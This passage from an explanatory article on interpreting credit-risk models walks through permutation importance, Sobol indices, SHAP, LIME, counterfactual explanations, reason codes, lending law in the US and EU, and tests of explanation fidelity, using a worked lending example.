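If the lending model includes the extra rule again, the average debt ratio is 35, and 35% of applicants have a ratio above 40, then the curve for missed payments is at 12 points for none, 17 for one and 24.1 for two. The second missed payment adds 5 points for applicants with a debt ratio of 40 or less and 11 for the others, but the curve shows only the average increase of 7.1, which hides the rule.

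"Isolated" means that the method varies one input as if it were unrelated to the others. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) warns that when inputs are strongly correlated, the average includes outputs for regions with no data, and the curve can mislead. The paper also notes an argument in the method's defence, that such curves can still be faithful to the model even where they describe the data poorly.

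### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis, divide up the variance of the model's output. The first-order index of an input is the share that the input accounts for alone. The total index adds the input's part in any combinations:

first-order index of j = Var(average output given input j) / Var(output)

total index of j = 1 − Var(average output given all inputs except j) / Var(output)

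Without the extra rule, the variance of the lending scores is 4² + 6² = 52. Missed payments account for 16 of this, or 31%, and debt for 36, or 69%. Because the effects add up, each input's first-order and total indices are equal. With the rule restored, the total index is higher than the first-order index, and the gap is the share of variance that arises only when the inputs act together. If 14% of applicants have missed at least two payments, that share is less than 2%. This figure is a fair description of the whole model, but it is easy to round to zero, and the rule behind it decides the outcome for an applicant with two missed payments and a debt ratio of 42.

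The calculation requires the model and a distribution of inputs but, like partial dependence, no loan outcomes. The shares separate this cleanly only if the inputs are independent. If missed payments turned out to have no connection with default, their Sobol index would still be 31%, but their permutation importance would drop to about zero, because scrambling a useless input makes the predictions no worse on average.

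Ewald and colleagues therefore separate measures that use only the model's output from those that compare it with the truth. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call the distinction artificial, because a model trained to predict outcomes already contains information about them. They are right about an ideal model. A client who is trying to find out whether the model is any good cannot assume an ideal one, and should ask which kind of ranking is on the slide. (Builders also make rankings by averaging the sizes of Shapley values over many decisions, which depends on how they calculate those values for one decision.)

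### How certain the ranking is

Importance scores are estimates, but builders rarely show them with a margin of error. In the lending example, the true permutation scores are 32 for missed payments and 72 for debt. With 1,000 test loans and one shuffle, a builder could expect 95% confidence intervals of roughly 6 to 58 and 35 to 109. Averaging over many shuffles would narrow them to about 13 to 51 and 47 to 97. The remaining uncertainty comes from which 1,000 people are in the test data, so more shuffling can't reduce it. Separating the intervals clearly would take about 4,000 loans, even though this model has only two inputs and one is more than twice as important as the other, so the order of the seventh and eighth inputs in a real model may well be noise.

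The scores also depend on which loans the builder uses to compute them. Ewald and colleagues cite work in which inputs of pure random noise looked important when researchers computed the scores on the training data. A model can memorise chance patterns in its training data, and scrambling the noise then makes its predictions on that data worse.

An interval can describe either one trained model or the procedure that trained it. To calculate an interval for one model, the builder splits the data once, trains on one part and tests on the other. To calculate one for the procedure, the builder retrains on many different samples and includes the variation between the resulting models. Because these samples overlap, the interval will be too narrow unless the builder corrects for the overlap. The first kind is enough for a client who will use one fixed model. If the builder retrains every quarter,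 the client needs the second kind, or the list of parameters approved in January may not describe the model in use by July.

Another check is to shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model, and compute the importance scores again. Shuffling breaks any real link between inputs and outcomes, so repeating this many times shows how high a useless input can score by chance. Ewald and colleagues also describe methods that report the range of an input's importance across many models of similar accuracy, since the builder could just as well have delivered any of them.

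Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid significance test for ordinary permutation importance, and they report that a standard t-test gives too many false positives, particularly when inputs are highly correlated. *xplainfi* lets users apply its inference methods to every importance measure it offers, with a warning if they use fewer than ten rounds of resampling, so a builder can easily produce an interval that nobody has shown to be reliable. Inference for removal scores has a stronger theoretical basis, and work on it continues. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) builds the inference into an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined.

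### Which score supports which claim

Ewald and colleagues worked out what each score implies about the world rather than about the model. The table lists their main results, along with the weaker claim that a model uses an input.

| Claim | Score that supports it | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| This model relies on the input | Permutation importance above zero | Fresh test data and reasonably realistic shuffled cases |
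| The input is related to default, taken alone | A model trained on this input alone beats a constant guess | Training found the best possible model |
| The input adds something the others lack | Removal score or conditional permutation score above zero | For removal, the best possible model both times; for conditional permutation, a correct account of how the inputs are related |
| Changing the input would change the default rate | None of these | An experiment, or knowledge of causes |

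Either the second or the third claim can be true when the other is false. If two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is whether they match, neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it. A near-copy of a useful input predicts well alone but adds nothing to a model that already has the original. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) warns against inferring the third claim from a test designed for the second.

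Researchers disagree about which claims permutation importance can support. Ewald and colleagues hold that it can support the second claim under strict conditions, but never the third. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that an ideal model ignores any input that adds nothing. Scrambling such an input does not worsen the model's predictions, so a score above zero supports the third claim.

An experiment by Ewald and colleagues suggests a limit to this reply. They generated 10,000 cases in which two almost identical inputs had nothing to do with the outcome, and trained a linear model on 7,000 of them. The model gave one input a weight of 0.36 and the other −0.36. On unshuffled cases the two cancelled out without harming the predictions, and the model explained over 99% of the variation. Shuffling either input broke the cancellation, so both looked important. The random forest they trained on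 the same data did not have this problem. The reply may therefore hold for many well-trained models, but until a client knows that theirs is one of them, a high permutation score is evidence only about the model.

A score of zero also does little to show that an input is unrelated to the outcome. Training may have missed a real pattern, or the input may affect the spread of outcomes but not their average. A model trained on squared error is fitted to predict only the average.

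### Drivers and levers

Clients usually want to act on the list. Even in a correct model that adjusts for the other inputs, a large coefficient on missed payments doesn't show that preventing them would reduce defaults.

Westreich and Greenland named the mistake after the second table in a typical medical paper, which lists the adjusted effect of every variable in one model. They imagine a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, adjusted for smoking and age because both may affect infection and stroke. If the model is right, the coefficient for HIV is its total effect. The coefficient for smoking looks like the same kind of number, but it leaves out any harm that smoking does by making infection more likely, because the model holds infection fixed. The coefficient for age similarly leaves out any effect that age has through smoking or infection.

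If an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke, the HIV coefficient is still correct, but the smoking coefficient is biased because it includes some of the hidden factor's effect. The age coefficient is biased too, because adjusting for smoking creates an artificial link between age and the hidden factor. In a 2026 review of such studies, Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo describe the general problem: one model applies the same adjustments to every variable, but different variables need different ones.

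The lending model has the same structure if heavy debt causes missed payments. Suppose that 10 extra points of debt ratio lead, on average, to 0.2 more missed payments, and that both weights are true causal effects. Helping a borrower cut the ratio by 10 points then lowers the risk by 5 points, 4 directly and 1 through fewer missed payments, although the debt ratio's coefficient alone suggests 4.

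The model has no data on job loss, which leads people to miss payments and later default, so part of the 5 points per missed payment is the effect of unemployment. Text-message reminders might halve the number of missed payments but leave unemployed borrowers just as likely to default. Job loss also distorts the weight on debt. Among applicants with two missed payments, those with little debt are more likely to have lost a job, because debt is less likely to explain their missed payments. Their defaults make low debt look less safe than it is.

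A parameter can help predict an outcome without causing it. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model that predicts dangerous blood clots in cancer patients. The model's developers started with twenty candidate inputs and kept two, the site of the tumour and the level of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood once clotting has begun. Although D-dimer is an excellent predictor, it is a poor target for treatment because it is a sign of a clot, not a cause.

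Arnold and colleagues go further and advise against ranking predictors in general, since the size and even the sign of each coefficient depend on which other predictors are in the model. This is sound advice for anyone who might read the ranking as a list of causes, but it is too strict for a builder who only wants to describe a model and who states the ranking's method and margin of error. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo would let researchers report all the coefficients, provided they write that an input "was associated with" the outcome and avoid phrases such as "protective factor". Although "drives" is already the standard word in client meetings, better wording would help clients too.

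Newer importance methods have the same problem. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attributions describe associations, and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. A lender that wants to know whether reminders prevent defaults has to send them to a random half of its borrowers and compare the default rates of the two halves.

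## The parameters behind a single decision

An overall ranking of a model's inputs does not explain why the lender refused a particular applicant. Someone with no missed payments and a debt ratio of 70 scores 26, just above the refusal line of 25. Missed payments added nothing to that score, however high they rank overall. To explain a single decision, builders either divide the score among the inputs or look for input changes that would have reversed it.

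### Dividing one score among its inputs

The refused applicant in the lending example has two missed payments, a debt ratio of 50 and a score of 34. Dividing up that score requires a reference case, here an applicant with no missed payments and a debt ratio of 30, who scores 10. The builder then has to split the 24-point difference in scores between missed payments and debt.

The obvious method is to turn the reference applicant into the refused one, one input at a time, and record how much each change adds to the score, but these amounts depend on the order of the changes. If missed payments increase first, the score rises from 10 to 20, and the extra debt then raises it to 34. If debt increases first, the score rises from 10 to 18, and the missed payments then raise it to 34. The method credits the extra 6 points for the combination to whichever input changes last.

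In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in game theory, where several people earn something together and have to divide it. His solution was to average each person's contribution over all possible orders. For the refused applicant, this gives:

| Order | Missed payments | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments change first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 34 − 20 = 14 |
| Debt changes first | 34 − 18 = 16 | 18 − 10 = 8 |
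| Average (the Shapley value) | 13 | 11 |

For a model with n inputs, the general formula is:

Shapley value of input i = sum, over every set S of the other inputs, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference values. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, it is always ½:

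missed payments = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (34 − 18) = 13

debt ratio = ½ × (18 − 10) + ½ × (34 − 20) = 11

Shapley values always add up to the difference from the reference case, here 24. Inputs with identical effects get equal values, and an input that never changes the score gets zero. If a score is the sum of two smaller models, each input's value is the sum of its values in those models. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

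Without the extra rule, missed payments would get 10 points and debt 8, so each input gets half of the rule's 6 points. But a client who reads "13 and 11" cannot tell that 6 of those points were added only because the applicant had both problems.

### How the reference case changes the reasons

Shapley's proof does not settle whom to compare the applicant with. Suppose the builder chooses a reference applicant with one missed payment instead of none, and the same debt ratio of 30. This person scores 15, which leaves 19 points to divide. Giving the reference applicant the second missed payment raises the score to 20, and giving them the extra debt instead raises it to 23, so:

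missed payments = ½ × (20 − 15) + ½ × (34 − 23) = 8

debt ratio = ½ × (23 − 15) + ½ × (34 − 20) = 11

Debt is now the leading reason for the refusal, although the model and the applicant have not changed. Both calculations are correct because they compare the applicant with different people. Missed payments explain more of the gap between this applicant and someone with a spotless record, while debt explains more of the gap with someone who has also missed a payment.

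Sarpong and Commey's survey of attribution methods lists several reference cases that builders can choose from, including a point where every input is zero, the population average and draws from the training data. In the lending model, the all-zero case would compare the applicant with somebody who has no debts and an impossible risk of −2%. Debt would then rank first, with 23 points to 13. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that anyone who reports the numbers should also report the assumptions.

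In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study of tools for explaining credit models, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) note that official American guidance lets a lender compare a refused applicant with the average of all applicants, or with applicants who only just passed. Lenders may also use other methods that produce substantially similar results.

Even applicants who only just passed can be quite different from each other. One with one missed payment and a debt ratio of 50 scores 23, and another with two missed payments and a debt ratio of 40 scores 24. The refused applicant differs from the first only in missed payments, which therefore account for the whole 11-point gap, and from the second only in debt ratio, which accounts for the whole 10-point gap. Averaging over both reference applicants gives 5.5 points for missed payments and 5 for debt, which are so close that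 a slightly different group of borderline applicants could reverse their order.

### What SHAP software approximates

The exact calculation requires a score for every possible set of inputs, and the number of sets doubles with each added input. Two inputs require 4 scores, while a credit model with 300 inputs would require about 2 followed by 90 zeros. SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, therefore usually approximates the values by sampling. For models made of decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP can calculate them exactly and quickly.

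Sampling error is seldom the main concern. In the lending example, every ordering of the parameters gives missed payments either 10 or 16 points, so the average over 100 random orderings would usually fall within 0.6 of the true value of 13. Changing the reference case had a larger effect, moving the same number from 13 to 8.

SHAP software also commonly averages over many reference applicants, and the builder has to decide how to fill in the inputs that are not in S, known as the absent inputs. There are two main options:

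- **Treat them as independent.** Draw the absent inputs from the reference applicants, whatever the present inputs are.
- **Condition on the present inputs.** Average the model's output only over people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in S.

These give the same answer only if the inputs are unrelated. Suppose the lending model also received a postcode but gave it no weight. Half of all applicants live in a postcode where everyone's debt ratio is 50, and the other half live in one where everyone's is 30. Debt adds 8 points to each score in the first group and nothing in the second, an average of 4. For someone in the first group, debt adds 4 points more than that average, and these 4 points have to be divided among the inputs.

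If the builder treats absent inputs as independent, changing the postcode never changes the score, so postcode gets 0 points and debt gets 4. If the builder conditions on the present inputs, knowing the postcode is enough to work out the debt ratio. Whichever input is added first then gets all 4 points, and the other gets none. Averaging the two orders gives each input 2 points, so the explanation includes postcode even though the model ignores it.

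For explaining a refusal, the independent version seems better, because it gives points only to inputs that the model uses. Like ordinary permutation importance, though, it runs the model on people who do not exist, and avoiding them again means estimating how all the inputs are related. The conditional version may suit someone who is checking for discrimination and wants to know that debt and postcode carry the same information. (These are not the only options, and a 2026 user study compared eight definitions of a Shapley value.)

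Builders also use SHAP to rank inputs for a whole model. They calculate the values for many applicants, drop the minus signs so that positive and negative values don't cancel out, and average the results. For example, if the average debt ratio is 35 and we leave out the extra rule, debt adds 6 points for an applicant with a ratio of 50 and subtracts 6 for one with a ratio of 20.

Like Sobol indices, these averages measure how far each input moves the score, not whether it improves the predictions. They can also give a low rank to an input that is rare but decisive. The bankruptcy from the earlier example, which adds 30 points for one applicant in 2,000, would average about 0.03 points and rank near the bottom.

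### How LIME differs

LIME and SHAP measure different things, although clients often see both as the same kind of bar chart. LIME generates artificial cases near the applicant, runs the model on them, and fits a simpler model, usually a linear one, to the results, with the closest cases counting most. The simpler model's weights are the explanation, and they describe how the score changes around the applicant. SHAP instead divides the difference between the applicant's score and that of a reference case among the parameters.

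The result depends on how close the artificial cases are to the real one. The refused applicant has a debt ratio of 50. If the artificial cases have ratios between 45 and 55, the fitted line rises by 0.4 points for each extra point of debt, the same as the weight in the formula. With equally weighted cases at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, the slope is 0.58, because the wider range includes the jump of 6 points just above 40. For missed payments, the scores with one, two and three are 23, 34 and 39. A straight line fitted to them rises by 8 points per missed payment, a number that is not in the model.

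LIME reports how well its simple model fits the artificial cases, which can show the builder that a straight line is a poor description. A client who sees only the chart would not see this measure of fit.

### Changes that would reverse the decision

The refused applicant may care more about what would have got them the loan than about how the 34 points break down. Either of two changes alone would have led to approval. One fewer missed payment would have lowered the score to 23, and a debt ratio of 40 would have lowered it to 10 + 10 + 4 = 24, because the extra rule applies only above 40.

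Statements like these are called counterfactuals. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs for which replacing all the values with chosen alternatives, such as population averages, changes the decision, but replacing only some of them does not. Missed payments are therefore one explanation of the refusal and debt is another. The two together are not an explanation, because replacing either one is enough to change the decision.

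In a model with hundreds of inputs, nobody can try every combination. Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose a search that starts with the inputs whose replacement lowers the score most, and adds others until the decision changes. For one refused borrower in their loan data, the explanations included an above-average loan amount and a below-average income. Replacing either one alone was enough to change the decision.

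The shortest explanation may be useless to the person who receives it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack and explains that it would not have done so if he were a woman. Their method lets the builder specify how hard each input is to change, so that the search looks for practical changes first. In the lending model, for example, the applicant can pay off debts but can only wait for a missed payment to become more than a year old.

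Someone has to choose how much each change counts. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that software usually searches for the case most similar to the applicant's that gets a different result, and that it is contentious whether such similarity can be measured sensibly. The lender's data cannot determine whether one missed payment is a smaller change than ten points of debt ratio.

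A counterfactual also describes the model, not what will happen if the applicant follows it. Blattner and colleagues give the example of an applicant who hears that lower credit card balances would help and takes out personal loans to pay off the cards. The balances fall, but the score may barely move. The lender may also have retrained the model by the time the applicant returns.

Huang and Grote doubt that a single counterfactual gives people enough to contest a decision, and propose letting them test a limited number of their own. Cutting the refused applicant's debt ratio from 50 to 41 lowers the score only to 30.4, which is still a refusal, but cutting it to 40 lowers the score to 24. Two or three such queries would reveal a threshold that the Shapley value of 11 does not show. They would also help people game the model, which is presumably one reason for the limit.

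### Large shares that change nothing

Shapley values and counterfactuals can disagree because the first explain a score and the second explain a decision. Suppose another builder offers the lender a model without the extra rule:

score = 10 + 6.5M + 0.55(D − 30)

The refused applicant again scores 34. Relative to an applicant with no missed payments and a debt ratio of 30, missed payments again get 13 points and debt gets 11. But with one fewer missed payment the score is now 27.5, and with a debt ratio of 40 it is 28.5. Neither change alone is enough for a loan, and the applicant would need both, which would lower the score to 22. The two builders would show the client identical charts for this applicant, but their models lead to different advice.

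Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed a more extreme case. Their system has three inputs, A, B and C, which can each be 0 or 1, and it acts when the score is at least 1:

score = A + B + 10AC + 10BC

If all three inputs are 1, the score is 22. Against a reference case of zeros, A and B get 6 points each and C gets 10. C can never affect the decision, even though its 10 points make it appear to be the main driver. If A or B is present, the score is at least 1 without C, and if both are absent, C adds nothing.

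One possible remedy is to calculate Shapley values for the decision itself, counting it as 1 if the system acts and 0 if it does not. C then gets zero, as it should, and A and B get ½ each. But A and B also get ½ each in a system that acts only when both are present. Removing either input stops that system from acting, while the original stops only if both are removed. So even Shapley values calculated for the decision do not show which changes would reverse it.

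Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not regard this as a fault in SHAP, which was built to explain predictions. If a lender uses the score to set an interest rate, every point costs the borrower money, so it makes sense to divide the points among the inputs. For a yes-or-no decision, counterfactuals are closer to what the applicant wants to know. Builders who have only SHAP values should at least rerun the model with the leading inputs changed before telling a client that those inputs caused the refusal.

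### From shares to stated reasons

Applicants rarely see Shapley values. The lender, or the builder on its behalf, converts them into a few standard phrases called reason codes by grouping related inputs, ranking the groups, choosing the top few and wording them. Each step can change what the applicant reads.

Suppose a larger version of the lending model gives a refused applicant these values:

| Input | Points |
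|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 6 |
| Short credit history | 4 |
| Payments 30 days late | 3 |
| Payments 60 days late | 2.5 |
| Payments 90 days late | 2 |
| Recent applications for credit | 1 |
| Steady income | −7 |

As listed, debt is the main reason for the refusal. If the lender groups the three kinds of late payment, they total 7.5 points and move to the top. Grouping is sensible here because three versions of the same problem would otherwise take up three places on the list, but whoever chooses the groups also partly decides which reason comes first.

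Ranking can mislead when a tool orders inputs by the absolute size of their contributions, ignoring the sign. Steady income would then top the ungrouped list, and the lender would cite a point in the applicant's favour as the main reason for refusing the loan.

Next, the lender chooses how many reasons to give. American guidance discourages giving more than four, or more than five if the number of recent credit enquiries is a key factor. Blattner and colleagues ask how much information remains when a lender reduces 100, 1,000 or 10,000 inputs to four codes. The reasons must also cover rules outside the model. A lender that automatically refuses everyone with a bankruptcy on file must give the bankruptcy as a reason, even if the model gave the applicant a good score.

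Finally, the lender has to word the reasons. The sample phrases in the American regulations range from the fairly informative "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" to the bare "Length of residence". Lenders often prefer broad phrases because regulators are familiar with them, applicants understand them more easily, and competitors learn little about the model from them.

Broad phrases can't describe combinations of inputs. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy summary of the study by Blattner and colleagues, considers a model in which late mortgage payments indicate much more risk when the mortgage is large. Telling the applicant about this combination would be more accurate, but the applicant might then prioritize paying down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans. Explaining the extra rule in the lending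 model could have the same effect, so a precise explanation isn't necessarily helpful.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to give the principal reasons when they refuse credit or offer worse terms because of a credit report. The rules do not prescribe a method for finding those reasons. Lenders do not have to explain how an input affected the decision, or even whether the applicant's value was too high or too low.

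In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the detailed rules, reminded lenders that they must validate the accuracy of any method that explains a complex model by approximating it. The bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the proper use of its sample forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying the withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

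The bureau has also removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, reports that two organisations represented by the center sued over this on 29 October 2026. Lenders have lost an official reminder that the reasons they give must be accurate, but the duty to give the real reasons doesn't depend on the guidance because it is in the Act itself.

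In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions and to receive meaningful information about the logic behind them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the right to information on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result could be.

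This comes very close to requiring a counterfactual. By that standard, it seems better to tell the client "with a debt ratio of 40 you would have scored 24 and received the loan" than "missed payments 13, debt ratio 11".

Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, consumers can request human intervention when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. This intervention includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision.

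Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on many high-risk AI systems, including those that score creditworthiness. It entitles affected people to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them that right. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027, so lenders should check which date is in force.

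Colorado is unusual in placing duties on the builder as well as the client. The state's new law, signed on 14 May 2026 according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a lender that refuses someone with the help of an automated system must describe the decision and the system's role in it in plain language within 30 days.

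The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person review the decision. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but doesn't need the source code or the weights. The builder must give the client the information the client reasonably needs for its notices, and must tell the client if it withholds any. A builder who has sold a model with only a ranked list of inputs may therefore need to provide more information before January.

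The Act requires the notice to describe the system's role and leaves the details to the state's attorney general. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the proposed rules also required the principal reasons for the outcome and disallowed generic statements about "internal policies". PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has since adopted its rules, which expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection. A notice under federal credit law can also serve as the Colorado notice, but only if it meets Colorado's requirements.

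### Testing the tools that produce reasons

A lender that must give accurate reasons for its decisions needs to know whether its software finds them. Nobody knows the true explanation of a decision by a model with hundreds of inputs, so the lender can't check the software's explanation against it. Blattner and colleagues at Stanford and FinRegLab designed tests that don't require knowing the true explanation, and published the updated results in July 2023.

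Seven companies that sell tools for explaining models took part in the study. Five of them completed the task of explaining refusals, and the researchers added four versions of free software. Every tool had to identify the four inputs that drove each refusal for the same 3,000 credit card applicants, taken from American credit records for 2009 to 2017. The cutoff for refusal was a 10% predicted chance of default. The models included a logistic regression with more than forty inputs and two complex models with hundreds, a neural network and one built from decision trees.

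In the first test, the researchers took a refused applicant and found the person most similar to them on the four named inputs. If those inputs drove the refusal, the model should usually refuse that person too. In the second test, they improved the four named inputs and measured how far the predicted chance of default fell. For comparison, they ran both tests with four inputs chosen at random.

The results below separate SHAP tools that chose the four largest positive values from LIME tools. Changes in predicted default are in percentage points.

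| Model and method | Similar applicants accepted | Change in predicted default | Refused applicants who would now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex models: LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Complex models: random inputs | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression: SHAP, largest positive values | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic regression: LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
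| Logistic regression: random inputs | 27% | +1 | 2% |

On the complex models, the SHAP tools clearly beat chance, while the LIME tools did little better than chance. "Improving" the inputs that LIME named even made the average applicant look slightly riskier. On the logistic regression, LIME did well, and it beat SHAP in the second test. This fits how LIME works, because it approximates a model with a straight line, which describes a simple model much better than a complex one.

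The comparison isn't entirely fair to LIME, because two of its three versions ranked inputs by absolute size and so could list points in the applicant's favour as reasons for refusal. SHAP tools that ranked this way also did worse than the others on the complex models, with up to 24% of similar applicants accepted. But ranking by absolute size can't explain the whole gap, because the best LIME result on those models was 20%, and the worst result for SHAP tools that used positive values was 6%.

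Even the good tools often gave different reasons. On the complex models, two SHAP tools that used positive values had an average of only 1.8 of the four inputs in common for the same applicant. Grouping inputs by what they described raised this to about 2.3, so part of the difference came from the tools picking different inputs from a set of similar ones. Two LIME tools had an average of 0.3 inputs in common.

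Changing the model also changed the reasons. The two complex models predicted defaults about equally well, but only 30% of the reasons that the same SHAP tool produced for them matched. A lender that switched from one to the other could keep about the same accuracy but give many refused applicants mostly new reasons.

The researchers also asked companies for a realistic route to approval within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. For the logistic regression, the suggestions averaged seven or eight changes per applicant, and 80% of applicants would have passed after making them. With one tool's suggestions, all applicants would have passed, but about half of the changes it proposed were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. For the complex models, the suggestions averaged 62 changes for the model built from decision trees and 137 for the neural network.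 An applicant could not act on 137 changes, and a notice with four reasons would leave out nearly all of them.

These results are several years old and apply to particular versions of the tools. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of many inputs from the companies, so the study could not test the last step, in which lenders turn inputs into reason codes. The researchers had no known correct explanations to check the tools against, so they could show that one tool did better than another, or better than chance, but not that any tool had found the true reasons.

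## Whether the list describes the model correctly

Anyone who concludes that an algorithm works because its listed inputs are sensible must first assume that those inputs are the ones that drive the model. This assumption can be true of a good model or a bad one. If a lending model relies on postcodes, an explanation that puts postcode first is correct and one that puts debt first is wrong, although the client would probably prefer the second.

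### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how well an explanation describes what a model does, whether or not the model is right. Researchers distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A client's expert approving a list of parameters is evidence of plausibility, but measuring fidelity requires changing the model's inputs and observing its output.

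One common test is to replace the listed inputs with reference values and check that the score changes a lot. The tester then restores those inputs, replaces all the others, and checks that the score barely changes. If a list of five inputs passes both checks in a 300-input model, those five account for most of that score.

A stricter measure, called infidelity, also checks the numbers attached to the inputs:

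infidelity = average over several changes of (change implied by the explanation − actual change)²

The refused applicant in the lending example has two missed payments, a debt ratio of 50 and a score of 34. SHAP attributed 13 points to missed payments and 11 to debt, relative to someone with no missed payments and a debt ratio of 30. The table shows a test of these numbers against two alternatives.

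| Change to the applicant | Actual fall in score | Implied by 13 and 11 | Implied by 14 and 12 | Implied by 16 and 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 16 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| Debt ratio of 30 | 14 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Both | 24 | 24 | 26 | 30 |
| Infidelity | | 6 | 4 | 12 |

No pair of numbers gets the infidelity down to zero, because the extra rule adds its 6 points only when both problems are present. The best pair depends on which changes the tester tries. Over all three changes, 14 and 12 do best. A tester who changes one input at a time would find 16 and 14 perfect, and a tester who only ever changes both would find no error in 13 and 11, or in 23 and 1. This happens in practice too. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which the method that did best on one fidelity measure often did worst on another, and they advise against treating any single measure as authoritative.

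Two cruder checks can expose an explanation that has nothing to do with the model. The tester either replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers or retrains the model on shuffled outcomes, then computes the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't describe what the model learned. Two well-known methods for explaining image classifiers failed the random-weights check. A method can pass both checks and still be useless, so the checks can only rule methods out.

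Not everyone runs such tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to survey 617 research papers on explainability and found that 56% claimed to evaluate fidelity. Of the 34 people they questioned about their own projects, eight had either assumed fidelity or not evaluated it.

### Tests on impossible applicants

All of these removal tests run the model on altered cases and, like permutation importance, can produce cases that never occur. Suppose the lender's model also receives the number of payments missed in the past two years. The refused applicant missed two in the past year, so setting the two-year count to zero without changing the one-year count creates an impossible applicant. If the score falls by 20 points, the tester can't tell whether the two-year count matters for real applicants or the model just behaves oddly on impossible ones. According to Sarpong and Commey,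 Hooker and colleagues showed that this kind of odd behaviour can account for all of an explanation's apparent fidelity.

Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting the top-ranked inputs, retraining the model, and checking whether accuracy falls further than it does after deleting random inputs. Because of the retraining, the model is never tested on an unfamiliar kind of case. But like other scores based on retraining, the result describes the retrained model rather than the one the client bought.

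The reference values also affect the results. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) examines methods that explain an image classifier by gradually turning a reference image, traditionally a black one, into the real image and adding up each pixel's effect along the way. Recent versions use an image generator to choose the intermediate steps, and their inventors reported large gains on fidelity tests. But these versions had also changed the reference image. When Kavak and Wachinger kept the new reference and went back to a straight path between the two images, the scores stayed the same or improved. Random noise as a reference also scored as well as the generators or better.

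The inventors of one of the reviewed methods steered it with a reward they had trained on the fidelity test itself. By their own figures, the steering made little difference, but it is a bad practice for a builder to copy, because passing a test is not independent evidence when the explanation was tuned to pass it. The experiments covered only images, though a credit model's explanation depends on a reference case in the same way.

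### Two records of the same income

Fidelity tests work best when each input can vary by itself. Suppose the lender records every applicant's income twice, as x1 from the employer's payroll and x2 from the application form. Both are standardised, so 0 is the average income and 1 is one standard deviation above it. If the two records always agree, each applicant gets the same score from all three formulas below. The table shows how each formula's score divides between the inputs for an applicant with an income of 1, compared with an average applicant.

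| Formula | Score | Share of payroll record | Share of form | What the client would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2·x1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | Only the payroll record matters |
| −x1 − x2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | Both records matter equally |
| −3·x1 + x2 | −2 | −3 | +1 | A higher income on the form raises the risk |

Each set of shares is correct for its formula. The loan data can't determine which formula is best, since all three make identical predictions, so the choice depends on the training procedure. One common procedure penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for −2·x1, 2 for −x1 − x2 and 10 for −3·x1 + x2. It would therefore produce −x1 − x2, and the client would hear that both records matter equally, which reflects the penalty more than it reflects borrowers. There is no limit to how strange the shares can get. For example, −102·x1 + 100·x2 also gives the same scores.

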